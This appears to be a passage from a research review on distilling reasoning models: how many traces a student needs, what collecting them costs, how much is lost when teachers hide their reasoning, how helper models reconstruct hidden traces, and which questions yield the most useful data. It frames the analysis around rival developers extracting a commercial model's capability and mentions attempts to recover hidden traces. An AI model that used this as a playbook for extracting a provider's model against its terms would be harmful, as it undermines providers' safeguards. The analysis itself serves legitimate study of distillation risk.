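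About a thousand traces are enough for a strong 32-billion-parameter student model on competition mathematics, but a 7-billion-parameter student needs several hundred times as many.

### Going through the same traces again

A developer can also get more from a dataset by training on it repeatedly. Liu and colleagues found that scores rose through the fifth pass over the data and levelled off around the sixth. By then the student has partly memorised the traces, which would normally make it worse on new questions. They suggest that memorising helps because the student has to continue from its own text during a test, not the teacher's, so early slips can throw off the rest of a long answer.

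*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, with the number of parameter updates held fixed, many passes over a small set of long traces improved models substantially more than fewer passes over a larger set. This held for several models, tests and data sources, and nobody has a good explanation for it yet.

This result makes it harder to tell how much of the gain in the size curves comes from the extra data itself. If every student makes the same number of passes over its data, the one with more data also gets more updates, so part of its gain may come from the longer training. That can't explain the whole effect, because Liu and colleagues trained each of their students until its accuracy stopped rising, and those with more data still scored higher. A developer with few traces can therefore make up only part of the difference by using extra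 computing power to repeat them.

### Coding agents

For a coding agent, a training example is usually a trajectory, the record of a whole session in which the model reads files, edits them, runs tests and reacts to the results. The standard benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real reported problems in open-source Python software.

Published datasets for software engineering are much smaller than those for mathematics. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SWE-Gym, an earlier project, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 14 points with fewer than 500 successful trajectories. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) used just over 8,000 and reached 38.0% with a student of the same size. Its scores kept improving as the data grew, with no sign of a plateau. The two results can't be plotted on one curve because SWE-Gym's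 is a gain and Skywork-SWE's is a final score.

The newer results depend heavily on how researchers produce the trajectories. *SERA* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, describes a 32-billion-parameter agent that scored 49.5%, or 54.2% when it could process twice as much text at once. Ai2 calculates that its method matches the older SWE-smith method at one fifty-seventh of the cost. It also estimates that specialising a student in one software project takes about 8,000 trajectories and $1,300, or 16 cents per trajectory, if the teacher runs on rented or owned chips.

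Student size also matters. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), fine-tuned students with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 13.0%, 20.2% and 27.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Fine-tuning raised the largest student's score on the benchmark's data-querying tasks from 0% to 60%. This suggests a new skill but doesn't prove it, since some categories have few tasks, and a model that fails every task in a handful of attempts might still succeed in a hundred.

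If each session took 50 requests, a developer would need 400,000 exchanges to collect 8,000 trajectories, and more if some sessions failed.

### What the distillation scaling laws cover

A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, produced one for distillation, which sounds like the answer to this section's question. They start from the usual law for ordinary training:

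$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$L$ is the average loss per token on text the model has not trained on, $N$ here is the number of model parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The other letters are positive constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The data term $B/D^{\beta}$ shrinks as data grows. If $\beta$ were 0.3, ten times as much data would halve it. Unlike the logarithmic rule, this equation implies that each tenfold increase in data reduces the loss by less than the one before, and that the total reduction has a limit.

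The distillation law predicts the student's loss from its size, the number of tokens it trains on and the teacher's loss. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, and that a better teacher could eventually produce a worse student. They also found that ordinary training does just as well as distillation when the student has enough data. Distillation does better only while the student's data or computing budget stays below a threshold, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses.

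But the experiments tested a different kind of distillation. The student models started untrained and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in ordinary web text. A rival developer starts with a model already trained on trillions of tokens and sees only the teacher's text. The students trained on between a few billion and 512 billion tokens, while DeepSeek's whole distillation set has 4.3 billion and a thousand traces of the same average length have about 5 million.

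The law also predicts loss rather than test scores, and with reasoning traces a lower loss does not always mean a higher score. In *Compress-Distill*, students trained on final answers alone sometimes reached a lower training loss than those trained on full traces, yet did far worse on the tests. Researchers would have to refit the law to fine-tuned reasoning models and show how loss translates into problems solved before they could use it to predict how gains grow with the number of traces.

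### What the data costs

The price of a dataset is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{N \times t \times p}{k}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples kept, $t$ is the average number of tokens in each, $p$ is the price per token, and $k$ is the share of collected responses that survives filtering. DeepSeek's examples average 5,355 tokens.

DeepSeek's accounts suggest the lowest realistic price. It spent 5,000 chip-hours creating its fine-tuning data, or $10,000 at its assumed rent of $2 per hour. That comes to about $2.30 per million tokens kept, including the cost of rejected responses. Customers of a commercial service pay the provider's price, for which the table uses an illustrative round number of $10 per million tokens. The total cost is proportional to this price. The table assumes that the developer keeps every response it buys, and ignores the much smaller cost of sending the questions.

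The figures in the training columns are for a 32-billion-parameter student. They are scaled up from the *s1* run, which took about 7 chip-hours for 4.7 million tokens, and use the same $2 per hour.

| Examples | Tokens | Cost at $2.30 per million | Cost at $10 per million | Training, chip-hours | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.4 million | $12 | $54 | 8 | $16 |
| 100,000 | 540 million | $1,200 | $5,400 | 790 | $1,600 |
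| 1,000,000 | 5.4 billion | $12,000 | $54,000 | 7,900 | $16,000 |

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so one pass over a million examples takes about $10^{21}$ operations for a 32-billion-parameter student. Pretraining the same model on a trillion tokens would take almost 200 times as many.

Filtering can make a small dataset much more expensive. The *s1* team kept 1,000 examples from 59,029 questions. If all the responses had DeepSeek's average length, generating them would have cost about $3,200 at $10 per million tokens, compared with $54 for only the 1,000 kept. Longer traces also cost more. Traces average about 11,600 tokens in a sample of 12,000 examples from Guha and colleagues' data, and that length would double every figure in the table.

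Shortening the traces before training saves computing time but doesn't lower the cost of collecting them, because the teacher model still has to generate them in full. In *Compress-Distill*, shortening cut the training tokens to between 12% and 30% of the original, but training on the full traces produced the most accurate student in every comparison.

Even a million traces would cost less than one engineer's annual salary at many AI companies, so cost alone would rarely stop a rival. But the returns diminish quickly. At $10 per million tokens and 11,600 tokens per trace, the first 100,000 traces for the 7-billion-parameter student would cost about $12,000 and add 39 points on AIME 2024, or about $300 per point. The next 1.1 million would cost about $128,000 and add 15 points, or nearly $9,000 per point.

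## How much is lost when only answers or summaries are visible?

Hiding the reasoning traces can eliminate the benefit of distillation, and training on answers alone can make a capable student model worse. In one 2026 experiment, training on DeepSeek-R1's final answers lowered a Qwen model's MATH500 score from 71.2% to 61.0%, while training on R1's full traces raised it to 72.2%. Adding reasoning summaries to the answers made little difference. But a second model can write plausible working from the visible text, and training on that working recovered between 40% and all of the loss in mathematics and science. Answers are more useful when they contain their working, as programs and proofs do.

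### One teacher, five kinds of training data

The team that developed trace inversion, a technique for writing a substitute for a hidden trace, ran the experiment. R1's traces are public, so the team could compare training with and without them. It fine-tuned two students, a Qwen model and a Llama model, on data for 10,000 questions. A provider could realistically worry about distillation at this scale. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it involves roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and brings a real improvement.

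Each student trained separately on R1's final answers, on summaries with answers, on traces from a weaker model distilled from R1, on reconstructed traces, and on R1's full traces. JEEBench contains problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Scores are percentages.

| Training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Qwen, LiveCodeBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench | Llama, LiveCodeBench |
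|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 42.1 | 16.6 | 13.1 |
| Final answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 25.4 | 44.0 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 45.8 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| Weaker model's traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 | 48.8 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| Reconstructed traces | 71.8 | 36.3 | 30.9 | 50.2 | 24.2 | 8.8 |
| R1's full traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 | 59.6 | 23.8 | 9.8 |

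The difference between two scores on 500 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so Qwen's fall to 61.0% after training on answers is too large to be chance, but its rise to 72.2% after training on R1's full traces could easily be. The full traces therefore produced little improvement that was detectable on MATH500, and nearly all of the 11-point gap between the two kinds of training comes from the drop caused by training on answers. On JEEBench, a rival without the traces would also miss a gain, since training on them added 15 points, while training on answers took away 7.

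Llama started from a much lower score, and training on R1's answers did not lower its scores in mathematics or science. But it learned very little from them, gaining 2 points on MATH500, compared with 17.5 from full traces. On LiveCodeBench, every kind of training lowered Llama's score, including training on full traces, so those results can't be used to measure how much is lost when the traces are hidden.

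Summaries with answers beat answers alone in all six columns, but only by 0.2 to 2.4 points.

### Why answers can make a student worse

Fine-tuning makes a student more likely to begin its replies the way the training examples begin. If every example goes straight from the question to a polished solution, the student learns to do the same. The teacher could write that solution only after long trial and error, which the student never saw and now tends to skip. Li and colleagues' student also got worse when they deleted the reasoning and kept the worked solutions. A student that rarely worked through problems at length before fine-tuning has less of that habit to lose, which may be why Llama did not get worse.

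The damage was much greater with GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Training on its answers cut Llama's MATH500 score from 42.1% to 13.0% and Qwen's LiveCodeBench score from 28.9% to 0.8%. Training on its summaries and answers together lowered Qwen's scores to 19.8% on MATH500 and 1.6% on JEEBench. Qwen more likely learned to reply in a form that doesn't lead to a usable answer than forgot that much mathematics. Raw summaries can be very poor training text, but the same summaries were useful once another model had expanded them.

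For agents too, training on incomplete reasoning can be worse than training on none. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's complete records of using websites succeeded at 41.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated sites. Removing the reasoning from the training data reduced this to 33.6%. Cutting off each block of reasoning after 500 characters, which teaches the student to stop mid-thought, reduced it to 31.0%, and cutting it off after 250 reduced it to 26.8%.

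The same researchers tried a teacher with a larger thinking budget, expecting richer data, but their student's success rate fell to 24.4%. They suspect that this teacher did more of its thinking internally and put less of it into the visible text, which would have left the student less to learn from.

### How much of a trace can go?

The value of a summary depends on how well a student model can learn from shortened reasoning traces. *Compress-Distill* has the largest controlled comparison, with 48 training runs: 14 on full traces, 28 on compressed ones and 6 on answers alone. Two large open-weight teacher models each produced about 283,000 correct traces, mostly for multiple-choice questions in medicine and mathematics. Two other models then rewrote every trace, keeping the essential steps and cutting the average length to 9–21% of the original.

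The table shows overall accuracy, in percent, for the three students that were trained on every kind of data from the larger teacher. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged, while full fine-tuning changes all the original parameters. The compressed traces come from the gentler of the two compressors.

| Student | Method | Full traces | Compressed traces | Answers only |
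|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | LoRA | 52.8 | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 65.7 | 62.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | LoRA | 86.2 | 83.0 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Full | 53.2 | 48.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | 71.5 | 66.5 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Full | 86.6 | 83.4 | 55.0 |

Across all 28 runs, students trained on compressed traces were 89% to 96% as accurate as those trained on full traces. Compressed traces kept a smaller share of the benefit, because a student that learned nothing from the traces would still get many questions right. Under LoRA, full traces raised the 9-billion-parameter student 8.1 points above its answers-only score, while compressed traces raised it 4.9 points, or about 60% as much. The figure was 45% for Llama and 84% for the smallest student.

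The collapses under full fine-tuning are mostly failures to produce a proper reply. Both Qwen students hit the length limit on 99.9% of questions, and Llama gave replies two tokens long. The 9-billion-parameter student scored 78.1% when trained on the same answers with LoRA, so a competent developer would probably avoid the worst of these results.

Shortening a trace by rewriting it also preserved more than cutting it off. When the researchers cut the full traces to the length of the most heavily compressed ones, Llama did substantially worse than with the compressed versions, and so did the smallest student under LoRA. Compression lowered scores most in medicine, by 5 to 9 points among the larger students, perhaps because medical traces are dense with facts such as doses and contraindications. In mathematics, Llama did better with compressed traces, scoring 70.2% against 67.1% under full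 fine-tuning. Students imitate the length of the traces they train on, and the Llama trained on full traces often reached the length limit before giving an answer.

These compressed traces are close to the best summaries a rival could get. The compressor had the whole trace and instructions to keep its logic intact, whereas a provider can leave anything out of the summaries it shows. That may be why compressed traces worked so well here, while R1's summaries helped so little when students trained on them directly.

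### Working written by a helper

Hidden reasoning traces are valuable enough that people have tried to get them. The Indian Express reports that researchers recovered some verbatim through a flaw the companies have since mitigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how the Chinese developer Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces.

A rival can reconstruct reasoning to train on without seeing the teacher's original. A question and its answer limit what the reasoning between them could have been, and a summary limits it further. So a helper model trained on openly available traces can write new reasoning that leads from the question to the answer. The new reasoning may look nothing like the teacher's, but it only has to be useful for training.

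The trace inversion results show how useful. The share of the gap that reconstruction closed is

$$\frac{\text{score with reconstructed traces} - \text{score with answers}}{\text{score with full traces} - \text{score with answers}}$$

The table applies this to the five cases with a real gap, using a helper that had learned only from the weaker model's traces.

| Student and test | Gap, points | Closed with summaries | Closed without summaries |
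|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 11.2 | 96% | 48% |
| Qwen, JEEBench | 22.1 | 67% | 37% |
| Qwen, LiveCodeBench | 7.8 | 71% | 10% |
| Llama, MATH500 | 15.6 | 40% | 5% |
| Llama, JEEBench | 6.6 | 106% | −14% |

The percentages are rough, since a 3-point error in one score would move the figure for Qwen on MATH500 by about a quarter of the gap. Still, the summaries made a large difference in every row. Students learned almost nothing extra from the summaries directly, but the helper wrote much better working when it had them. A provider that returns summaries therefore reveals more than the answers-and-summaries row of the first table indicates.

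Another helper model, trained on R1's own traces, did better, and its reconstructions sometimes worked better than the real traces. Qwen reached 74.4% on MATH500 after training on these reconstructions. But a rival that could already train on the teacher's traces would not need a helper to reconstruct them.

When GPT-5.4 mini is the teacher, there are no real traces to compare against, and it is less clear which model the student's skill came from. Qwen scored 76.0% on MATH500 and 43.7% on JEEBench after training on the stronger helper's reconstructions. Training directly on R1's public traces, without GPT-5.4 mini, gave 72.2% and 43.7%. R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so a rival could have trained on R1's traces alone with little loss in accuracy.

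The results with the weaker helper are better evidence that the student learned from the commercial model. Qwen scored 63.2% and 19.7% when trained on the weaker model's own traces. It scored 73.2% and 31.6% when trained on traces that the helper, itself trained on the weaker model's traces, reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. The commercial outputs therefore added 10 to 12 points for a developer without a strong open model to learn from. This case matters most to a frontier company because no open model matches its best one.

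Qwen scored higher when it was trained on more responses from GPT-5.4 mini. With 5,000 responses, it scored 67.0% on MATH500, which is below its score before this training, and with 15,000 it scored 80.8%. On JEEBench, the same increase in responses raised its score from 38.8% to 44.5%. Buying 10,000 responses cost $173.

### Does invented working hold up elsewhere?

Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, built a single helper that works for many teachers and reconstructs their working without using summaries. They tested it on GPT-5.6-Luna, another commercial model. The student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a tiny model with no training in following instructions, started at 27.2% on GSM8K and 15.0% on MATH500. Training on Luna's visible responses raised its scores to 42.8% and 23.4%. Training on the same responses with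 reconstructed working added raised them to 51.8% and 29.8%, a further gain of 8.93 and 6.40 points.

Those gains are 4.6 and 2.3 times their standard errors, though each comes from a single training run. Training on the visible responses alone produced 64% of the total improvement on GSM8K and 57% on MATH500. Answers therefore helped this student a lot, whereas R1's answers had lowered the more capable Qwen's score by 10 points. This student started at 27% on school word problems, and a model at that level can learn a lot just from seeing how to set out a solution.

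Shen and colleagues also compared reconstructions with the real traces of four open models. Students trained on the reconstructions did better in 10 of 12 comparisons, but four of those wins were on GPQA, where every student scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The other six wins came from eight comparisons in mathematics. With one teacher, 1,250 reconstructed examples produced 79% of the GSM8K gain that 5,000 produced.

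Surprisingly, invented working sometimes trains a student better than real reasoning does. The trace inversion team suggests a possible reason, which is that R1's traces are full of dead ends that a helper that knows the answer leaves out. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) suspects that students learn more easily from working in the style of their own model family, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding about familiar words. Wang trained a Qwen student on 5,000 coding examples with answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Replacing the reasoning in the examples with working in Qwen's style raised the score from 64.6% to 68.3% on HumanEval+ and from 52.4% to 59.5% on MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems.

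This is weak evidence. The first gain is six problems out of 164, Wang ran each version once, and the lower-scoring student's HumanEval+ score had swung between 34% and 66% during training. Wang also promotes a data service based on the method. And since Anthropic does not return full traces, Fable 5's "own reasoning" in this comparison may have been summaries. The failure of trace inversion is more informative, because it evidently means that reconstructions that suit mathematics can be useless for code. When Wang applied trace inversion to answers from GPT-6.1, the student scored 3.7% and 6.6%, compared with 59.2% and 60.1% with Wang's own reconstructions of the same answers.

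Reasoning written to reach a known answer can also do harm in mathematics. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write working for 935 problems twice, once seeing only the problem and once also seeing the right answer, with a request to produce reasoning that led to it. They kept only working that ended correctly and trained a copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on working written without the answers scored 95.1% on MATH500, the same as before training, while the other scored 78.9%. On AIME problems the difference was 27 points.

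Reasoning written to reach a known answer tends to state that answer early and then justify it. A student model that learns this habit performs poorly when it doesn't know the answer. Lee and colleagues found that their student with this habit wrote longer responses than the other copy and failed to finish 7.4% of MATH500 problems, compared with 0.4%. The request to reach the answer caused most of the drop in score. When they showed the model the answer but told it to derive the answer first, the score recovered to 90.7%.

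Different starting points may explain why this result seems to conflict with the success of trace inversion. Lee and colleagues' student already scored 95%, so it had little room to improve and already had a good method that it could lose. The trace inversion helper had also learned from genuine traces what it looks like to work towards an unknown answer, while Qwen3-8B was following a request to rationalise. Similarly, Shen and colleagues found that reasoning from their trained helper usually worked better than reasoning from much larger models that they had simply asked to fill in the steps. The amount of reasoning written with the answer in view may matter as well. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026), students improved when explanations of known answers replaced only the failed traces, and got worse when the answers were in view throughout.

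### When the answer is enough

Some answers show most of the procedure themselves. For example, a program that finds greatest common divisors includes the steps of dividing, keeping the remainder and repeating until the remainder is zero, so a student model trained on the program sees the whole procedure. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) found that removing the working hurt a student model's performance in mathematics but not in code.

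That holds best for short programs. The trace inversion paper trained Llama on bare answers for the programming questions and reconstructed working for everything else. Llama's HumanEval+ score rose from 20.7% to 51.2%, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 10.0% to 5.3%. LiveCodeBench uses competition problems, which take planning that the finished code doesn't record. Qwen also did better on such problems when trained on R1's traces than on R1's answers.

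A proof also consists of its steps, although it omits the failed attempts. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing those steps would do as much harm to a researcher who wants the proof as to a rival who wants to train on it. Some questions, by contrast, need hardly any derivation. Lee and colleagues found no penalty from their backward-written working on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science.

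A rival can also use bare answers to mark the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning, rather than as examples to imitate, provided the answers are easy to compare and usually right. R1 gets about 8% of MATH500 problems wrong, so a similar share of the marks based on its answers to such problems would be wrong. Marking only the answer also rewards a wrong method that happens to reach the right result. Even so, Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning after distillation nearly closed the gap between students trained on expanded summaries and students trained on full traces.

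## Which questions draw out the most useful training data?

The most useful questions are ones the student usually fails but the teacher can solve, and they come from a few good sources. In the largest set of controlled experiments, changing only the source of the mathematics questions changed a student's mathematics score by 20 points, while checking the teacher's answers did not help. Methods from 2026 that choose examples by the student's uncertainty do help, but less than their headline results suggest.

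### How many requests teach something new?

Suppose a developer sends a teacher 10,000 questions with known answers. The student already solves 70% of them, which leaves 3,000. If the teacher solves 80% of those, the developer gets 2,400 correct examples of work that the student couldn't do. In general, the number of useful examples is

$$U = N(1-s)\,t$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $s$ is the share that the student already solves, and $t$ is the share of the remainder that the teacher solves. Here each useful example costs about 4.2 requests. If the developer first tries the questions on its own model and sends the teacher only the 3,000 failures, the cost falls to 1.25 requests.

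The student has more to learn from the teacher on harder questions, but the teacher also fails more of them. If the student solved 20% of the 10,000 questions and the teacher solved half of the rest, the yield would be 4,000 questions that only the teacher solved. If the student solved none and the teacher solved 5%, the yield would be 500.

Both kinds of screening need answers that a program can check. Without them, the developer can't tell which questions the student failed or separate the 2,400 correct responses from the 600 wrong ones.

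The count is a rough guide because it treats every question as either known or unknown. A student that scores 70% may solve each problem 70% of the time, in which case it could still learn from all of them. Wrong responses may also help, since students have improved after training on traces with wrong final answers.

### How hard should a question be?

In *PACED*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of a problem depends on the student's pass rate $p$, the share of its attempts that succeed. They used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, as the student. For each mathematics problem, they computed the gradient, the direction in which training on the teacher's solution would push the student's parameters. Gradients from problems that the student solved about half the time tended to point the same way, while those from problems it nearly always or almost never solved largely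 cancelled out.

The team therefore gave each problem a weight of

$$w = p(1-p)$$

which is 0.25 for a problem that the student solves half the time and zero for one that it always or never solves. Before training, the student's pass rate was above 80% on about 32% of the problems and below 20% on another 17%, so nearly half the set carried a weak signal. Weighting raised the trained student's score on AIME 2024 from 21.2% to 25.1%, and on AIME 2025 from 17.0% to 20.6%. Simply dropping the easiest and hardest problems gave 23.7% and 18.8%, at least half of the gain. The weighted student also lost less general knowledge, falling 1.4 points on a broad test instead of 2.9.

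A rival couldn't copy this experiment exactly, because the student trained on the teacher's token probabilities and not just its text. The formula also discards some problems the student can occasionally solve, because Xu and colleagues estimated each pass rate from eight attempts. A student with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all eight about 66% of the time.

The *LIMO* problems were even harder, but the student model trained on them had 32 billion parameters. A model that size may be able to learn from a solution to a problem it always fails, while a much smaller one may not.

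### What OpenThoughts tested

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which choices make good reasoning data. In the main series, they built a set of 31,600 examples for each option, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it, and tested the resulting model on eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. They usually kept the option with the best overall average before moving on to the next choice. The table shows some of the mathematics results, averaged over AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023, a contest easier than AIME. Before this training, the model averaged 46.3%.

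| Choice | Option | Score (%) | Alternative | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Best of those tested | 58.8 | Worst of those tested | 38.6 |
| Mixing | Best source alone | 60.1 | Best 16 sources | 50.3 |
| Question filter | Longest answers from GPT-4.1-mini | 66.0 | Random questions | 56.6 |
| Responses per question | 1 | 66.0 | 16 | 63.6 |
| Answer filter | Random half of the answers | 64.8 | Answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct | 61.4 |
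| Teacher | QwQ-32B | 71.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8 |

Three of these experiments used essentially the same recipe, with unfiltered questions from the best source and answers from R1, but their students scored 58.8%, 60.1% and 56.6%. Differences of less than about 4 points therefore mean little, including those from changing the number of responses or the answer filter.

The team compared 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. R1 answered all of them, so the differences came from the questions. Questions written by models were at least as useful as those written by people. In mathematics, the best model-written set led to a score of 58.8%, and the best human-written set to 58.5%. A poor source can make the student worse, as when training on a set of database-query questions lowered its average over the eight benchmarks by about 10 points, to 21.6%. Some sources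 were too small, so the team repeated their questions to reach 31,600. A low score may therefore reflect too few different questions as well as poor ones.

Using questions from only one or two sources worked best in all three subjects. Each source the team added ranked below those already in the mix, so the result shows that variety didn't make up for weaker questions. It doesn't show that variety itself is harmful.

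Skills also transferred unevenly. Training on the best source of mathematics questions raised the average science score from 29% to 46% but lowered the programming score from 17% to 12%. A developer that wants its model to improve at both mathematics and programming therefore needs questions in each subject.

The team tried several ways of selecting difficult questions. Choosing those that drew the longest answers from a small commercial model added 9.4 points in mathematics and 6.3 in science. For programming questions, the filter with the highest average over all eight benchmarks kept those that another model rated as hard. But on the programming benchmarks alone, the student scored 27.7%, no better than the 28.6% from random questions. The length filter can also fail badly. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the mathematics answers instead of GPT-4.1-mini, the student's score fell to 10.2%.

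**Responses per question.** Every set had 31,600 examples, so the sets with 16 responses per question contained only about 2,000 questions, yet they were nearly as useful as sets with 31,600 questions and one response to each. According to the paper's main text, four responses per question worked best for mathematics, but one response ranked first in the full results.

**Answer filter.** None of the methods for removing bad answers clearly beat keeping a random selection. In tests on an older dataset, checking answers lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1% to 64.5%. Checking may give poor results because it removes the hardest questions, which the teacher most often gets wrong. The 600 wrong responses in the earlier calculation may therefore be worth keeping for a small student.

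QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on JEEBench. The team also had Claude 3.7 rewrite some of the science and programming answers, but student models learned less from those rewrites than from R1's answers.

Guha and colleagues then used the winning choices to build a larger dataset of 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. Each question has 16 responses, so the dataset covers roughly 75,000 questions. They selected these from a much larger pool, with 3 million questions entering the mathematics filter alone.

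The team chose its methods by their results on eight benchmarks, so scores on those may overstate the final model's ability. It therefore held back four other benchmarks until the end. The student's score rose from 8.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025, from 2.0% to 42.7% on another 2025 school mathematics competition, and from 16.3% to 51.7% on newer LiveCodeBench problems. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. Over all 12 benchmarks, the student averaged 55.3%, 12.4 points above DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter distilled model.

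### Choosing by the student's uncertainty

A language model's uncertainty about the next token has a standard measure, entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$$

where $P(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is torn equally between two tokens.

In *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) scored each trace by adding up the entropy of the 0.5% of its tokens that were most uncertain. These tend to be the points where the reasoning could have gone several ways. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on different parts of a public dataset and averaged its scores on seven mathematics tests.

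| Training traces | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 31.8 |
| Highest-scoring 80% | 34.6 |
| Highest-scoring 20% | 31.3 |
| Longest 20% | 29.1 |
| Random 20% | 23.9 |
| Middling difficulty, 20% | 23.3 |
| Lowest-scoring 20% | 11.8 |

Training on the selected fifth of the data worked as well as training on all of it. But the method adds up values across a trace's tokens, so it favours long traces. It gained 7.5 points over a random choice, and choosing the longest traces alone gained about 5. Longer traces also contain more text to learn from. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) also found that the longest traces trained student models better than the shortest, although they had more redundant steps.

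The poor result for middling difficulty may not contradict Xu and colleagues, because the difficulty scores came with the dataset and weren't this student's own pass rates. A problem of average difficulty for one model may be trivial or unsolvable for another.

Scoring questions before requesting traces would save requests, because a developer that scores finished traces has to pay for all of them. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* has the student answer each multiple-choice question in a single token and measures the student's entropy. High entropy may only mean that the question is ambiguous, so the method subtracts the entropy of two larger models on the same question. Questions with a large difference should be ones the student can learn to answer. Before each round of training, the method recalculates the student's entropy and draws new examples.

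Three small student models trained this way averaged 57.2% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 51.6% after ordinary distillation. But the new method also added some bare answers to the training data. With the same added answers and randomly chosen questions, the students averaged 55.1%, so the choice of questions accounted for about 2 points of the gain.

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, choose questions using only the start of the teacher's reasoning. Their method, SFTProbe, collects the first 100 tokens of reasoning on each question, in which the teacher usually restates the problem. It measures how badly slightly altered copies of the student predict those tokens, and drops the questions that seem easy. For the remaining questions, it collects the first 1,000 tokens, groups similar traces, and samples evenly from the groups. The teacher writes full traces only for the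 selected questions.

A student model trained on 5,000 examples matched one trained on the 89,000 mathematics examples in the first OpenThoughts dataset, and one trained on 7,500 scored 2.5 points higher. That dataset is a fairly weak baseline, since the OpenThoughts team's later datasets produced much better students. The method also needs a teacher model whose reasoning trace is visible, which rules out the big American services because they hide theirs.

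### How much does variety add?

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared sets of traces that reason in varied ways with sets of similar ones from the same pool. After identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, students that started from varied traces scored 4.9 to 18.5 points higher in mathematics. Few developers would choose similar traces on purpose, so random selection is a more realistic baseline. Compared with random selection, choosing varied traces raised average scores by a relative 1.2% to 10.8%, which would raise a score of 50% to between 50.6% and 55.4%.

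Selecting traces doesn't always help much. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a model trained on the 15,607 best-structured traces in a pool scored 69.5%, and one trained on a random 15,607 scored 69.0%. The researchers had predicted a gap of more than 2 points. Training on the full pool of 62,562 traces also gave 69.5%, so better selection had little room to raise the score. Selection probably matters most when a developer can use only a few examples, as in *s1*, where a model trained on 1,000 chosen traces did better than one trained on a random 1,000.

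### Four ways to use a teacher

In all of these experiments, the teacher solves problems and the student learns to imitate its text, with a correction at every token. A teacher can also demonstrate tool use, grade the student's attempts, or write new tasks for the student.

**Demonstrating work with tools** produces a record of commands, their results and the teacher's reactions, so the student can learn to recover from errors as well as to plan. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared 95 sources of tool-use tasks by training an 8-billion-parameter student on 10,000 of these records from each source. The resulting students scored between 0% and 32% on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

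The best source for SWE-bench was a set of artificial software bugs, but training on it gave only 6.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Questions from a computer-help forum gave 10.9% on Terminal-Bench but only 13.3% on SWE-bench. Training on a mixture of the best four sources gave 29.3% on SWE-bench and 8.2% on Terminal-Bench, a better balance than any single source. Mixing probably helped because the sources taught different skills.

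Harder tasks were again more useful. Training on tasks that drew long responses from GPT-5 beat training on random tasks by about 3 points on average. Trajectories with at least five turns also produced better student models, even when the total amount of text was the same.

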